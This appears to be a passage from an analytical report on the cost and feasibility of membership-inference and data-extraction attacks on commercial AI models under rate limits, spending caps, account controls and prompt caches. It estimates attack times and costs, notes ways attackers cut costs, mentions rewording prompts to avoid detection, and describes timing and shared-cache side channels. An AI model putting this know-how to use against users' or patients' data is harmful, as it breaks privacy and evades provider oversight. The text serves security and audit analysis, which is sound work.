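An attacker limited to fewer calls would lose little. When Yin and colleagues asked each question twice instead of four times, KCMP's AUC on LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 0.598 to 0.585. Hu and colleagues' results improved noticeably when they went from five descriptions per image to ten, but only marginally beyond ten. Extra calls reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't reduce the differences between easy and hard images.

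### Current limits

Providers limit tokens as well as requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three sets of standard limits for Claude Fable 5.2, the lowest of which allows 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra.

If each call uses 1,300 input tokens and 300 output tokens, Fable 5.2 would run out of output tokens at 333 calls a minute, well below its limit of 4,000 requests, while GPT-6 Astra would allow 625 calls a minute. The input figure is realistic for a medium-sized picture, since OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for an image 1,024 pixels square. The output figure allows for a 70-token description and some hidden reasoning.

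OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so each call would cost 2.8 cents.

| Attack on 600 images | Time on Fable 5.2, lowest standard limits | Time on GPT-6 Astra, lowest paid tier | Cost on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA-MIA | 2 minutes | 1.1 minutes | $18 |
| Repeated descriptions | 18 minutes | 10 minutes | $168 |
| KCMP | 31 minutes | 16 minutes | $286 |
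| Sampling one probability | 12.4 days | 6.6 days | $166,000 |

These figures depend on how long the model reasons. At 2,000 output tokens per call, Fable 5.2's rate limit would allow only 50 calls a minute, and the repeated descriptions would take two hours. On GPT-6 Astra they would cost $678, which would still not stop anyone with a serious reason to run the test.

Request settings also affect how long an attack takes. OpenAI counts a request's maximum output length towards the token limit if that length exceeds the request's estimated size. An attacker who left the maximum at 128,000 tokens would get fewer than eight calls a minute, and KCMP would take 22 hours instead of 16 minutes. Anthropic counts only the tokens the model actually generates.

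Older models were much cheaper to test. At the prices Yin and colleagues used, KCMP's 10,200 calls would cost about $6 on Claude 3.7, $8 on GPT-4o and $14 on Gemini 2.5. These figures are based on images of only 300 by 350 pixels and leave out the cost of the answers, which matters if the model reasons before answering but not if it only picks an option from a list.

### What the limits prevent

Rate limits are barely an obstacle for a photographer with a few hundred pictures. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.60 on single images, so that by the pooling rule she needs 83 pictures for 95% precision. Even at 17 calls per picture, the test takes about four minutes on Fable 5.2 and would cost $40 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Finding suitable comparison pictures is still harder than working within the rate limits.

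For sampling, by contrast, money is a bigger obstacle than time. In its highest tier, OpenAI allows 15,000 requests a minute for GPT-6 Astra, enough to finish the 5.94 million calls in under seven hours. But OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and may reject requests from those who grow faster. Building up to the full rate would take about two hours, so the whole job would take about eight hours and cost $166,000.

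Attackers can reduce that bill:

- OpenAI charges half price for batch jobs, which customers submit together and collect later. This brings the cost down to $83,000.
- Sampling repeats the same request, so the provider may be able to reuse its earlier processing of the image and prompt. If all 1,300 input tokens qualified for OpenAI's cached rate, the cost without batching would be about $97,000.
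- A newer model may cost less. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth below GPT-6 Astra.

Sampling is affordable on a small model. The same job would cost about $830 on GPT-6 Luna at OpenAI's discounted rates of $0.05 and $0.25 per million tokens. But Luna returns token probabilities when reasoning is off, so an attacker would seldom need to estimate them by sampling, and the models on which sampling would be useful are expensive to sample.

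Searching a large set of images for training data is feasible but gives poor results. Running CSA-MIA on a million images would take about 50 hours at Fable 5.2's lowest standard limits, and would cost $28,000 on GPT-6 Astra. If 1% of the images were in the training data, and the attack did as well as it did on GPT-4, about 95% of the images it flagged would not be training data.

The feasibility of extraction varies more, because it depends on how readily the model reproduces the text. A novel of 80,000 words is about 108,000 tokens, which would cost $5.40 as output on GPT-6 Astra. If the attacker asked for it in 100 pieces and sent the whole conversation again each time, the input would add about $53. Rate limits therefore offer almost no protection for a book that the model will write out, and refusals and filters matter far more. Extracting an item that the model rarely reproduces is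 harder. Hayes and colleagues estimated that the easiest of their items would take 230,000 attempts. At 333 calls a minute, that is 11.5 hours. Repeating this for thousands of items would be impractical for most people.

### Monthly caps

A monthly spending cap can restrict an attacker more than the per-minute limit. Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500 in its Start tier, $1,000 in Build and $200,000 in Scale. If calls to Claude cost the same as calls to GPT-6 Astra, $500 would pay for about 17,900 calls, which a customer could make in 54 minutes. At that price, the sampling job would fit within one month's cap in the Scale tier but would take almost 28 years in the Start tier. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each organization.

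Batch jobs avoid some rate limits. Anthropic exempts batches from its limits on sudden growth in usage and accepts up to 100,000 requests per batch, enough for all of KCMP's calls for 600 images. OpenAI caps the input tokens a customer can have queued. The three-million-token cap in its lowest paid tier allows about 2,300 image calls, but the cap in its highest tier would allow the entire sampling job.

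A hospital that builds an assistant on a commercial model can set its own usage limits in addition to the model provider's. OpenAI suggests daily, weekly or monthly limits for individual users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds them. Such limits would slow an attempt to map the whole image database but would do little to protect a single patient. In the MrM example given earlier, an attacker needed 3.75 attempts on average to get the model to name three hidden objects in a stored scan, which would fit within almost any daily limit.

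### Controls on accounts

An attacker who wants more capacity could open more accounts. Adding users to one organization doesn't help, because OpenAI and Anthropic both apply their limits to the whole organization.

OpenAI automatically moves an organization to a tier with higher limits when its total credit purchases reach set thresholds, so an attacker can buy a higher rate. Anthropic also assigns tiers automatically, but customers can't move up by depositing money or buying credit. They can ask for higher limits if they use at least half of their current ones. New organizations may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. If those limits were a tenth of the lowest standard ones, getting ten descriptions of each of 600 images would take three hours instead of 18 minutes.

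Identity checks would make each additional account harder to get, which matters to someone who needs hundreds. But a person testing one portfolio needs only one account and may be willing to use their real name.

Bans depend on the provider noticing the attack. A request for an accurate description of a photograph looks like ordinary captioning, so CSA-MIA would probably be hard to spot. KCMP is easier to recognize because its prompts tell the model that it has seen the image in its training data, although an attacker could reword them. Sending one request 9,900 times would also be easy to notice.

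Providers also look for customers who query a model on a huge scale to train a copy on its answers. Catching them shows that monitoring can detect large volumes and groups of coordinated accounts, but it is weak evidence that monitoring would detect a membership test. Training a copy requires examples of everything the new model is supposed to do, whereas CSA-MIA requires 660 captions from one account.

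Some restrictions depend on when a customer joined. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users; existing users can fine-tune only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and only for the coming months. New OpenAI customers therefore cannot use CatShift, which fine-tunes the suspect model through the provider's API, whereas a lower rate limit would only have delayed them.

OpenAI cites abuse, fair access and server load as reasons for its rate limits, and Anthropic cites misuse and capacity. Neither company mentions the privacy of training data.

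### The cost to auditors

Outside auditors face the same limits, and a careful audit takes many more calls than a careless accusation. In the first section's example, 95% precision required a false-positive rate of about one in 4,700. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, an auditor would have to test about 14,100 known non-members without a single false positive. With $n$ non-members and no false positives, the upper limit on the rate is roughly

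$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{3}{n}$$

With KCMP, that is about 240,000 calls, which would take only 12 hours at 333 calls a minute but cost $6,700 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Under a spending cap of $1,000 a month, the auditor would need nearly seven months, and the provider might retire the model in that time. An accuser who skipped this check could test 600 pictures in half an hour.

Planted items are cheaper to check. The earlier example had 110 pictures with 1,000 possible versions of each. At one call per version, ranking all the versions would take 110,000 calls and 5.5 hours, and would cost about $3,100.

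Terms of use that ban extracting data could prohibit audits as well as theft, because both may involve prompting a model to reproduce training text. An auditor who lost their account halfway through could not complete the audit. A safe harbor, in which the company promises in writing not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules, would reduce this risk. It would not by itself give researchers token probabilities or a way to find out which images the company had used for training.

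*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, as well as outside information such as its documentation and training data. For membership questions, access to the training data would be more useful than access to the internal workings, for the reasons given earlier.

### Timing and prompt caches

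An attacker can still measure the response time when a filter removes the answer. A block that arrives almost at once probably happened before the model ran, while one that arrives after several seconds may have followed a complete answer. As the previous section explained, only a block that comes after the model has run can reveal anything about its training data. Network delays and busy servers also affect the timing, so an attacker would have to repeat the request.

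Prompt caches can leak information about other requests. A provider can store the result of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse it if the same beginning arrives again soon, which saves time and money. Anthropic counts tokens read from the cache separately from other input tokens, so a customer can tell whether the cache was used without timing the response.

If customers shared a cache, an attacker could send a guess at someone else's prompt and check whether the service had already processed it. With images, the attacker would need the same file and the same preceding text, so the attack would suit someone checking whether a known scan had been submitted with a standard hospital prompt. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this leak between customers, but if a company runs its whole service from one account, its users may still share a cache.

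A cache hit is evidence that someone sent the material recently, not that the model was trained on it, because the cache stores processed prompts and the provider discards them after a while. An attacker also has to avoid causing the hit themselves, since sending a guess may cache it, and a second attempt would then find it there.
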